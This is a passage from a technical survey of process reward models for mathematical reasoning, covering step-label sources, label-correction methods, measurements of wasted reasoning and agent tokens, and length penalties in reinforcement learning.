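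A model can be good at solving problems but poor at finding mistakes in attempted solutions. Ding and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 83.6% of MATH problems on the first try. When judging ProcessBench's MATH attempts, it accepted 96.8% of the sound ones but located only 14.8% of the mistakes.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared all three sources of labels. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The judge was a general-purpose Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The table gives F1 on each part of ProcessBench:

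| Source of labels | Labelled samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Labels from completions gave the best result on the easiest problems, but the score fell from 74.0 there to below 20 on the two hardest sets. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on completion labels accepted only 41% of the sound attempts, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. This fits the calculation above, in which a right step on a hard problem often gets a "wrong" label.

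Comparing the judge with completions is cleaner than comparing either with human labels, because both were used to label the same attempts. PRM800K has different problems, its attempts were written by a different model, and its labellers saw mostly attempts chosen for being convincingly wrong. Some of the advantage of human labels could come from these differences, or from ProcessBench using the same standard as PRM800K, a human decision about the first mistake. Still, the model trained on PRM800K also did best on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems.

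How well a judge grades steps depends heavily on which model is used. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.2 when it graded ProcessBench attempts directly, compared with 46.5 for the smaller model that learned from its labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. A developer using a more recent reasoning model as the judge could therefore expect much better labels than the Qwen team had in early 2025.

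The Qwen team also applied a consensus filter, which kept an attempt only if the judge and the completions placed the first mistake at the same step. About 40% of the data passed. Training on this subset gave much better results than training on all the completion labels, and about the same results as training on all the judge's labels.

An example with invented numbers shows why agreement helps. Suppose a ten-step attempt contains a mistake, and each source independently finds the right step half the time. Otherwise it picks at random from the other nine steps and "no mistake". Both sources will be right 25% of the time and will agree on the same wrong answer 2.5% of the time. The filter therefore keeps 27.5% of the attempts, and about 91% of those have the right label. The filter works only to the extent that the two sources make different mistakes. If the judge overlooks the same subtle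 errors that the completions repair, the filter will keep the wrong labels.

In a larger run, the team began with 3 million samples, kept 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3.

### A correct step and a promising position

Zhang and colleagues argue that completion labels have a more fundamental problem than noise. A process reward model is meant to judge whether a step is correct, but completions estimate the chance of success after that step. The two can differ even with unlimited completions.

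The difference is clearest in attempts that reach the right answer through a flawed step. The attempt itself shows that a model can still reach the right answer after that step, so labels based on completions will tend to mark the step as correct. ProcessBench contains 259 such attempts at Omni-MATH problems. A Qwen model trained on the labels from Wang and colleagues found the mistake in 1.2% of them, and the same model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

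The distinction also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole attempt. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole attempt is correct. If each score is instead the chance that the attempt will succeed, the product has no such meaning. Suppose that chance is 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after four successive steps. The attempt has ended correctly, but the product is only 0.32 because it counts the early uncertainty repeatedly, even though the last value already reflects every step. The Qwen team found that the last score worked best for models trained on completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or judges.

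The ranking of the sources can even depend on the test. When the three reward models in the table above chose among eight attempts at each problem, the order was reversed. Average accuracy was 65.9% with completion labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. Taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are small, but the reversal makes sense, because this test checks only the final answer and completion labels are predictions of the final answer.

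The right kind of label depends on its use. Someone who wants to know which line to fix needs to know whether each step is correct, while someone deciding whether a particular model should continue needs that model's chance of success. Problems arise when one label is substituted for the other. The Qwen team found that if completions must serve as labels of correctness, the best rule is the most lenient one, which rejects a step only if all eight completions fail. Results worsened steadily as they raised the threshold from one success in eight to seven. After consensus filtering, hard labels also did much better than soft ones, probably because soft labels give many correct steps on difficult problems a low score.

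### Correcting the labels

Several groups have tried to remove some of the errors in completion labels while still using little human labour. Ding and colleagues first compared completion labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. Completion labels that placed the first mistake too early were usually on problems the model rarely solved. When the labels placed it too late, the model had often been repairing the mistake for a few steps before it failed. The stronger Qwen model's late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

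Their method, SCAN, therefore avoids problems that the model rarely solves. It uses completions only to label attempts with wrong final answers. It adds attempts with right answers to the training data as entirely correct, which saves computation but will include some flawed ones. For steps close to the apparent mistake, SCAN also divides the chance of success by the model's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If two of eight completions succeed, the raw score is 0.25. On a problem that the model solves 25% of the time from the start, the corrected score is 1, since the position is no worse than the starting one. On a problem that it solves 80% of the time, the score is 0.31.

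A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench after training on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding samples from two other models raised the score to 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of a model trained on PRM800K. But the gain came from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, the model with the added samples accepted 53% of the sound attempts, compared with 86% for the one trained on PRM800K.

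Xie and colleagues addressed repaired mistakes more directly. A judge model checks whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, that completion no longer counts as a success for the step. With a small judge of 7 billion parameters, agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

They then trained a reward model on the corrected labels. Wherever the model's score differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score, then started training again. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original completion labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after three rounds of revision by the reward model.

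One attempt in the study treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on ordinary completion labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The judge's corrections reduced the score to 42.6, and the rounds of revision reduced it to 35.8.

The revision stage assumes that when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. This assumption seems to have held here, but a reward model that has learned a systematic mistake would add it to the labels and then learn it again from them. The researchers tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and did not use the scores for reinforcement learning.

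### Learning about steps from final answers

Another approach trains a reward model to judge steps from final answers, without step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that an attempt is wrong if it contains at least one mistake and right otherwise. After each step, the reward model estimates the probability that the attempt so far contains a mistake. Training combines these estimates into one for the whole attempt and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong.

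The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest. In practice this fails, because the position after the last step already includes the whole attempt. The reward model can satisfy the training objective by judging only that position and giving the earlier ones a meaningless constant score, and in preliminary experiments it did. Jia and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

estimate for the attempt = Σ wₜpₜ, with each weight wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

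Here pₜ is the estimated probability of a mistake by step t. A small α gives nearly all the weight to the highest estimates, and a large α gives every step about the same weight. If the four estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. Every step has some weight, so the reward model can't ignore the early ones.

Final answers can provide evidence about individual steps because a sound beginning will sometimes lead to a right answer, while a beginning with an unrepaired mistake should not. The researchers prove that, with a small enough α, the correct step labels best satisfy the training objective. The proof requires a limit on how much more often sound beginnings appear in wrong attempts than in right ones. That ratio can be very large on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a sound opening line shared by all its attempts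 appears in 19 wrong attempts for every right one, which is weak evidence that the line is sound.

The results follow that pattern. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.7 on GSM8K but only 19.9 on Omni-MATH, with an average of 40.2. A different model with 3 billion parameters averaged 37.6. Reward models trained on ordinary completion labels for the same attempts averaged 27.8 and 21.8, so the method did better while avoiding the extra sampling. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it still trails human step labels. The method also used a few of these labels indirectly, since the researchers chose α based on scores on ProcessBench's MATH attempts.

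Another experiment replaced the final-answer check with human judgements from PRM800K of whether each attempt contained any mistake. The resulting reward model performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. This suggests that right answers reached through flawed reasoning cause a good part of the gap, although the problems and the underlying model also differed.

Repaired mistakes are a further difficulty, because an attempt can contain a mistake and still be valid by the end. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model this explicitly. Their reward model estimates two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability that the reasoning is currently sound is then:

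sound now = sound before × (1 − break) + unsound before × repair

If a step has a break probability of 0.8, the probability that the reasoning is sound falls from 1 to 0.2. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, it rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.75. Human labels train this probability at individual steps, and final-answer labels train it at the end. Because each step's probability depends on the ones before it, training on the final-answer labels also adjusts the estimates at earlier steps.

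This lets a small number of step labels and a larger number of final-answer labels reinforce each other. In a test using a fifth of PRM800K, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 58.3 on ProcessBench when trained with step labels only, 56.2 with final-answer labels only and 65.8 with both. A judge model had already removed doubtful cases from the final-answer data, so 56.2 is not quite the score that unfiltered data would give.

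When Gan and colleagues set the repair probability to zero, the ProcessBench score fell only from 65.8 to 64.5. But ProcessBench only tests whether a model finds the first mistake, so it is a poor test of whether the model recognizes repairs. PRM800K has hardly any labels after the first mistake, so the reward model must learn about repairs mainly from final answers. To check the repair estimates, the researchers had another language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps. The estimates were generally higher where that model labelled a repair, but a human-labelled set of repaired attempts would be a much better test.

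### Training without labels or answers

All these methods need at least a known final answer or a capable judge. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without step labels or known answers, using only the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to possible labels. They insert a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first mistake, then measure the probability the language model assigns to those signs.

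For example, suppose the language model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to a plus sign after three successive steps. The first mistake is then at step one with probability 0.1, at step two with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and at step three with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11. The remaining 0.16 is the probability that there is no mistake.

The main improvement comes from scoring many attempts together. The language model scores each attempt given the earlier attempts and their proposed labels, so labels that are consistent across attempts get a high score. The researchers then train a reward model to propose labels with high joint scores. They found that the score could also become very high if the labels put every attempt's first mistake at the same step, wherever the mistakes really were, so they had to add a correction.

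A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged an F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 when it judged each attempt separately. The gains were largest on the two hardest sets. All the other reward models have 7 billion parameters. The next table compares the results by difficulty.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
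| Completions that agree with a large judge (Zhang and colleagues) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Completions, corrected for the model's success rate (Ding and colleagues) | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
| Completions, corrected by a small judge and revised (Xie and colleagues) | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| Final answers only (Jia and colleagues) | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
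| No labels or answers (Gadetsky and colleagues) | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |

Of the methods that avoid both human step labels and a large judge, two have a higher average than PRM800K, but none beats it on OlympiadBench or Omni-MATH. The only method in the table that beats PRM800K on either benchmark uses a judge about ten times the size of the reward model it trains. The unsupervised method does surprisingly well on hard problems, probably because it doesn't depend on whether a model can finish them.

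The method still relies on some human input. Its training attempts came from PRM800K, and OpenAI had selected most of those using known answers and a reward model trained on human labels. The method also depends on which mistakes the language model can already detect. Joint scoring can make the model's judgements more consistent, but if the model labels the same false argument as correct in every attempt, the training signal won't correct the error.

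## Measuring how much of the work was wasted

A step can be correct and still be unnecessary, so correctness labels don't show how much of an attempt was wasted. Counting tokens is the simplest alternative, but a long attempt may only mean that the problem was hard. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found that token use rises roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty in essentially every model. Length also varies by chance. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a comparison in which repeated calls with the same question differed substantially in cost.

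*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead proposes measuring the proportion of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in its deeper layers. This may be a better measure of effort than length, but a model can also put effort into unnecessary work.

To measure waste, researchers compare an attempt with a shorter version of itself, which they make by stopping the attempt early or by deleting passages. Most of this work concerns overthinking, which means continuing to reason after further reasoning has stopped helping. (Underthinking is the opposite fault, dropping a promising approach too soon.)

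### Tokens after the answer first appears

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to locate each possible answer within an attempt. They examined 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems by each of eight reasoning models. Between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens came after the first possible answer, depending on the model, and this extra text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the later passages did not change the answer, and generally fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing their formatting.

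A model may be able to give its final answer before it finishes reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) asked models for a trial answer after each reasoning step and found the first step where it matched the model's own final answer. Across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after that step.

A developer may not be able to remove half of the reasoning, because the calculation uses the final answer, which nobody knows while the attempt is running. The calculation also treats right and wrong final answers alike. If a trial answer matches the final one early, changes several times and then returns to it, the calculation counts all the reasoning in between as unnecessary.

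Min and colleagues tested two stopping rules that don't need the final answer. Stopping as soon as the model was more than 95% confident in its trial answer gave a wrong answer 44% of the time, and stopping after three identical trial answers in a row did so 64% of the time. Some of these attempts would have failed anyway, but the full attempt went on to reach the right answer in 42% of the first rule's wrong stops and 55% of the second's. Multiplying the second rule's averages suggests that about a third of its stops would have prevented a later correction.

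The researchers' own method also lets the reasoning run until it starts to repeat itself. It saved 26% of tokens with no loss of average accuracy, a little over half the saving one might expect from the hindsight measure.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability a model gives its answer after each step. They found that this probability often jumps in a single step and then hardly changes. By predicting this point from the model's internal activity, they shortened reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

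### When further reasoning turns a right answer wrong

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls overthinking verbose if the model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and still ends with it, which only uses up tokens. It calls overthinking harmful if the model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one.

To tell them apart, they cut each attempt off after every step and added a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which prompted the model to answer at once. Unlike completions, this form of truncation probing measures how good the model's answer would be if it stopped at that step.

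The researchers then calculated how well a model would do if an ideal rule always stopped it at its first right answer. On the 2025 AIME, one Qwen3 model's accuracy would rise from 58.3% to 91.7%, and its average attempt would shrink from 372.5 steps to 29.9. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy would rise from 55.8% to 77.9%.

These gains equal the rate of harmful overthinking by definition, because the ideal rule gives credit whenever any trial answer is right, so they include lucky guesses. If a model guessed afresh at each of ten steps on a question with four options, it would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real trial answers are not independent guesses, and in tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). That counts against guessing as the main explanation, but the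 gains are still best treated as an upper limit.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each stopping point. This gives an accuracy for every point in an attempt. They found the earliest point with the highest accuracy and defined two measures from it:

overthinking ratio = share of thinking tokens that come after that point

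accuracy degradation = accuracy at that point − accuracy at the end

Averaged over six models and four groups of benchmarks, the overthinking ratio was 64.3% and the accuracy degradation was 9.03 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Thinking tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
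| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.88 points |

MATH500 had the most unnecessary reasoning but lost the least accuracy, so a developer who looked only at tokens would concentrate on a benchmark with very little accuracy to recover. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the overthinking ratio and the loss of accuracy had a weak negative correlation of −0.33. Both also varied between attempts by the same model at the same question, by an average of 20 and 10 points respectively.

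The method probably exaggerates both, because it picks the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout an attempt. An average attempt in the study had 8,281 thinking tokens and so about 32 stopping points. With 16 independent answers at each point, the highest estimate would be about 75% by chance alone. The attempt would appear to lose 25 points of accuracy, and more than half of its tokens would typically seem to come after the peak. The effect is much smaller when the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, as it will be at many points.

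Shortening attempts can increase the reported rate of harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops an attempt once the trial answer has stayed the same for five steps. It reduced the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

The size of that rise is doubtful. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of attempts that were right at any point, and shortening the same attempts cannot increase that share. But the reported figures add up to 76.6% before shortening and 82.7% after, so the two settings probably involved different attempts or different ways of counting. This doesn't affect the fall in accuracy, which is enough to show that stopping sooner did not make the answers more reliable.

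### Deleting or altering passages

Stopping an attempt early can only reveal waste at its end. To find waste elsewhere, researchers remove or alter a passage and see whether anything changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small changes to the numbers in a step, asks the model for an answer, and calls the step decorative if the answer hardly depends on it.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced steps with unrelated text from other attempts. Replacing steps that had seemed unnecessary in a truncation test changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark, where replacing the seemingly unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by 8.8 points.

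A passage can matter even if removing it changes nothing. If an attempt calculates the same number twice, either calculation can be removed, but removing both may ruin the attempt. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) encountered this problem when it altered one important step at a time, because models could often recover the answer from the other steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an explicit answer at the end of the text can override the reasoning before it. A test that leaves that answer in place may show only that the model can copy it.

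When a model acts in a simulated environment, researchers can remove an action and replay the others. In one example from *TrajEvolve* (2026), an agent (a model that uses tools or takes actions over many turns) has to put a clean knife on a side table. It searches two drawers before finding the knife elsewhere. The task still succeeds when the replay leaves out the drawer searches, so the method labels all four of those steps redundant. But the agent didn't know where the knife was, so its search may have been sensible.

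### The November 2026 study of agents

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tried to separate this kind of search from plain repetition. They recorded six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in customer service, software engineering and general tool use. A judge model read each complete attempt and quoted everything that could go without losing useful work. It sorted these passages into four patterns:

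| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | Repeating information already in the context | Copying out a policy from the instructions |
| Duplicate-fetch | Retrieving unchanged information again | Reading the same unedited file twice |
| Padding | Text that doesn't advance the task | A long expression of sympathy to a customer |
| Detour | Exploration that seemed reasonable but proved unnecessary | Trying a plausible fix that leads nowhere |

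The researchers call the first three patterns strict waste because they can generally be removed without losing useful work. They count detours separately because some exploration is necessary, and an agent can't always know in advance which exploration that will be.

Under the judge's instructions, copying out the rule that basic economy tickets are not refundable is restating, but concluding that a particular booking is not refundable because it is basic economy is useful. Neither the rule nor the booking contained that conclusion.

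About 18% of output tokens were waste. The share varied more between benchmarks than between models. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another agent used in total to solve the same task. Detours were generally the largest category of waste for almost all the models, which Zeng and colleagues think is because agents have to explore unfamiliar tools and environments.

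#### Testing the judge by deletion

To check whether the judge was right, the researchers deleted passages from attempts by Kimi-K3, a model whose full reasoning is visible. In the first test, they removed the strict waste from the beginning of an attempt and let the model continue. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, success rates were the same with and without the deletions at all three points they tried. On MCP-Atlas, which tests general tool use, deletions after the second or third turn also made little difference.

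The exception was deletions after the first turn on MCP-Atlas, where success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. If the deletions had no effect, all nine changes would go in the same direction only about once in 256 times. The judge had marked 47.5% of the model's text in that turn. Success may have fallen because restating the task at the start helps the model plan the rest of its work, but the study doesn't test this.

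The second test compared the model's next action with and without the marked passages, using 16 samples of each. Removing the passages caused a statistically significant change in the mix of actions at 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. Removing all earlier reasoning did so at 25.0% and 37.9% of turns, respectively. At the test's significance level, about 5% of turns would show a change by chance, so the 3.0% result is negligible, but the 10.5% result probably reflects a small real effect.

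In the third test, another judge edited the reasoning during the attempt. At each turn, it deleted restated text and padding, and the model then chose its action from what was left.

| What the judge deleted | SWE-bench Verified: reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | MCP-Atlas: reasoning deleted | MCP-Atlas: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
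| Restated text and padding | 41% | 89.5% | 46% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 100% | 73.0% | 100% | 56.0% |

The software results are good evidence that later actions didn't depend on the deleted text. The MCP-Atlas result is less clear. Success fell by 9 points when all the reasoning was deleted and by 2.7 when only the marked passages were, so some of the marked text may have been useful.

A developer who wants to train a model not to write such passages needs to know whether it would reason as well without ever writing them. The tests don't show this. In the online test, the judge deleted the passages after the model had written them, and the model wrote the rest of its reasoning for that turn with them still in its context.

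The tests also covered only strict waste. The researchers could not delete detours during an attempt, because recognizing one may require information from later in the attempt. The measurement of detours, the largest category of waste, therefore depends only on the judge's opinion.

#### More effort and no network

Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3 on the same tasks at four levels of reasoning effort. Going from no reasoning to Low slightly improved success and used fewer tokens overall, because the model wrote less outside its reasoning. Success rose from 69.7% at Low to 78.4% at High. Max used 0.80 million more tokens than High with no measurable gain.

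Most of the extra reasoning at Max did not count as waste. On tasks the model solved at both High and Max, attempts at Max cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. By this measure, the model did about 60% more useful work at Max to solve the same tasks.

When agents working on SWE-bench Verified lost internet access, they often kept trying to install software or find other ways to reach resources that were no longer available. They produced substantially more output, yet the measured share of waste fell. The judge treated many of the retries as reasonable when it considered each one alone, so it did not mark them as removable. A method that looks for removable passages misses this kind of waste because it comes from continuing at all, not from any particular passage.

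Failed retries are like the empty blocks in the earlier stopping example. Trying to reach a server once may be sensible, but a twentieth attempt is much harder to justify if the first nineteen failed for the same reason.

The software that connects a model to its tools, known as a harness, can also create waste. Three of the harnesses in the study started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused errors and repeated retries. A training signal that penalized those retries would punish the model for a fault in the harness.

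### Checks that rarely find an error

Suppose a model checks a calculation once per attempt, and the check catches an error in one attempt out of twenty. In the other nineteen, deleting the check would change nothing. If a trainer gives +1 to a check that catches an error and −1 to one that doesn't, the average reward is −0.9, and the model will learn to stop checking.

That could lose more than it saves. If each check takes 100 tokens and an attempt otherwise takes 5,000, checking makes attempts 2% longer. If every error it catches would have led to a wrong answer, checking also raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. Getting that gain meant running the nineteen checks that found nothing as well as the one that found an error. Labeling each check in hindsight would count those nineteen as waste, even though the value comes from the habit of checking in that kind of situation.

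Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied how models check their earlier results in mathematical reasoning. GPT-5 labelled about 85–95% of these checks as only confirming the earlier result. When the researchers interrupted every check with an instruction to move on, attempts became 11–13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested.

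They also tried a selective version, which looks up the 30 most similar checks in a record of past attempts and interrupts the model only if more than 80% of them were unnecessary. This shortened attempts by 8–9% and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. The 80% rule would usually still block a check that succeeds once in twenty times. Accuracy rose as the researchers raised the threshold, up to a threshold of about 95%, which suggests that some of these rarely successful checks were worth keeping.

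Text that was useless in the attempt where it occurred can still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on successful attempts by other models, cut off at either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer. Both training sets had the same number of tokens, so the one with longer attempts covered only about half as many questions. Training on it still gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text shows the model more ways of solving each problem.

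Whether a search counts as waste also depends on what information the person judging it may use. *DetourBench* (2026) calculates the fewest actions that could complete each task, given full knowledge of the environment. An agent that takes 15 actions when 12 would do has a detour score of 25%. *DetourBench* states explicitly that this score doesn't prove any particular action was unreasonable. In 95 of 99 failures, agents ran out of allowed actions, but only 7.6% of the actions in failed attempts were invalid or repeated. Much of the excess may have come from choosing between options that looked alike.

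*LAMB* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts an action as redundant only if the information available beforehand showed it was unnecessary. Under this rule, searching an unopened drawer for the knife is not redundant. This makes the rule a fairer basis for a training signal.

*LAMB* also counts a retry as redundant if it doesn't address the cause of the earlier failure. This rule would catch the simplest retries in the experiment without internet access. It might miss an agent that tried a different route each time, unless someone also estimated how likely another route was to work after so many had failed.

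## Rewarding short answers or steady progress

To separate waste from useful work, a developer has to judge each passage or action. Penalizing every token, useful or not, avoids most of these judgements. Another option is to reward the model whenever a stretch of reasoning brings it closer to a right answer.

### A price on length

The simplest length penalty is:

reward = correct − price × length

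Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.02 per thousand tokens. On a hard problem, the model can work for 30,000 tokens and succeed 30% of the time, or guess after 1,000 tokens and succeed 2% of the time. The long attempt has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, and the guess has 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. Training will therefore teach the model to guess, although guessing makes it 15 times less likely to be right.

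The same token penalty works well on an easier problem. If 30,000 tokens of work succeed 90% of the time, the long attempt has an expected reward of 0.30 after the penalty, so the model should do the work. On the hard problem, the long attempt beats the guess only if the penalty is below about 0.0097 per thousand tokens. Lowering it that far would also halve the penalty for wasted tokens on every other problem.

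Many developers therefore apply the length penalty only to right answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out the basic version, in which a right answer earns 1 − penalty rate × length and a wrong answer earns 0. The long attempt then has an expected reward of 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.12, compared with about 0.02 for the guess, so the reward favors the long attempt.

However, a wrong attempt now earns zero whether it takes 2,000 tokens or 60,000, so the reward does not discourage the model from continuing with a hopeless approach. The length penalty also has to be small enough that a right answer earns more than a wrong one. At 0.04 per thousand tokens, a right answer after 30,000 tokens would earn −0.20, which is less than the zero for a wrong answer.

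One way to limit that risk is Arora and Zanette's penalty, which is based on how long a right answer is compared with other right answers to the same problem. An S-shaped function limits the deduction, so if the maximum is 0.2, a right answer always earns between 0.8 and 1.

Another version, the Adaptive Length Penalty, multiplies the penalty on each token by the model's current success rate on the problem. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this penalizes length more on easy problems than on hard ones. If the model began to guess on a hard problem, its success rate would fall, which would lower the penalty and encourage longer reasoning again.

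| Version | Reward | Long attempt | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt pays | correct − price × length | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Only right answers pay | correct × (1 − price × length) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Price scaled by a 30% success rate | correct − 0.3 × price × length | 0.12 | 0.01 |

There are many other versions of the length penalty. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) adds a separate penalty for words that signal reflection, which it counts by matching keywords. Short-RL, one of the methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), applies the length penalty only to correct answers or switches it off when accuracy drops.

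### How group scores change the price

Lowering the length penalty doesn't always reduce the pressure on the model to shorten its attempts, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose a group contains two wrong attempts, one with 9,000 tokens and one with 11,000. With only an outcome reward, both earn zero and the group has no effect. If every attempt is also penalized for length, the shorter one scores +1 and the longer one −1. These scores are the same whether the penalty is 0.02 or 0.0002, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. Problems the model cannot solve then train it to fail in fewer tokens. Discarding groups with no right answer, as DAPO does, removes this particular effect.

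When only right answers earn a reward and scores are normalized within each group, the size of the length penalty cancels out in groups where every attempt is right, so a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. In a group of eight with one right answer, that attempt scores +2.65 whatever its length, provided its reward stays positive. The pressure to be short is therefore strongest on problems the model has already mastered. This is mostly what a developer wants, but the pressure doesn't weaken as the attempts get shorter.

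*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 reward designs by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. When the reward penalized length on every attempt, the average response on MATH-500 shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0%. The paper calls this reward collapse and reports it in all eight cases where the length signal varied continuously for wrong answers, and in one of the other six.

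They attribute the collapse to the rescaling, arguing that scores can grow without limit as the lengths in a group become more alike. Scores in a group of 16 actually can't exceed about 3.9, but they also don't shrink as the lengths converge, which is enough to keep pushing the model towards shorter attempts.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that a length penalty on wrong answers causes collapse even at a weight of 0.01. The evidence for this is weaker. Their published formula for those runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of what they assume in their explanation. One of the two runs with no length penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, at about the same point in training as the run with a weight of 0.01.

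Their remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. The model trained with ACOER reached 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model. Training for accuracy alone had already cut tokens by 26%, so the bonus accounts only for the rest of the reduction. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

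*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also reports collapse under earlier length penalties. It instead trains a separate model to score how concise the reasoning is, and counts that score only in combination with the outcome.

### How short is too short

A length penalty can raise accuracy as well as save tokens. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with penalties of several kinds and strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty got 19.5% with over 12,000. But for Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did about as well as the best penalty.

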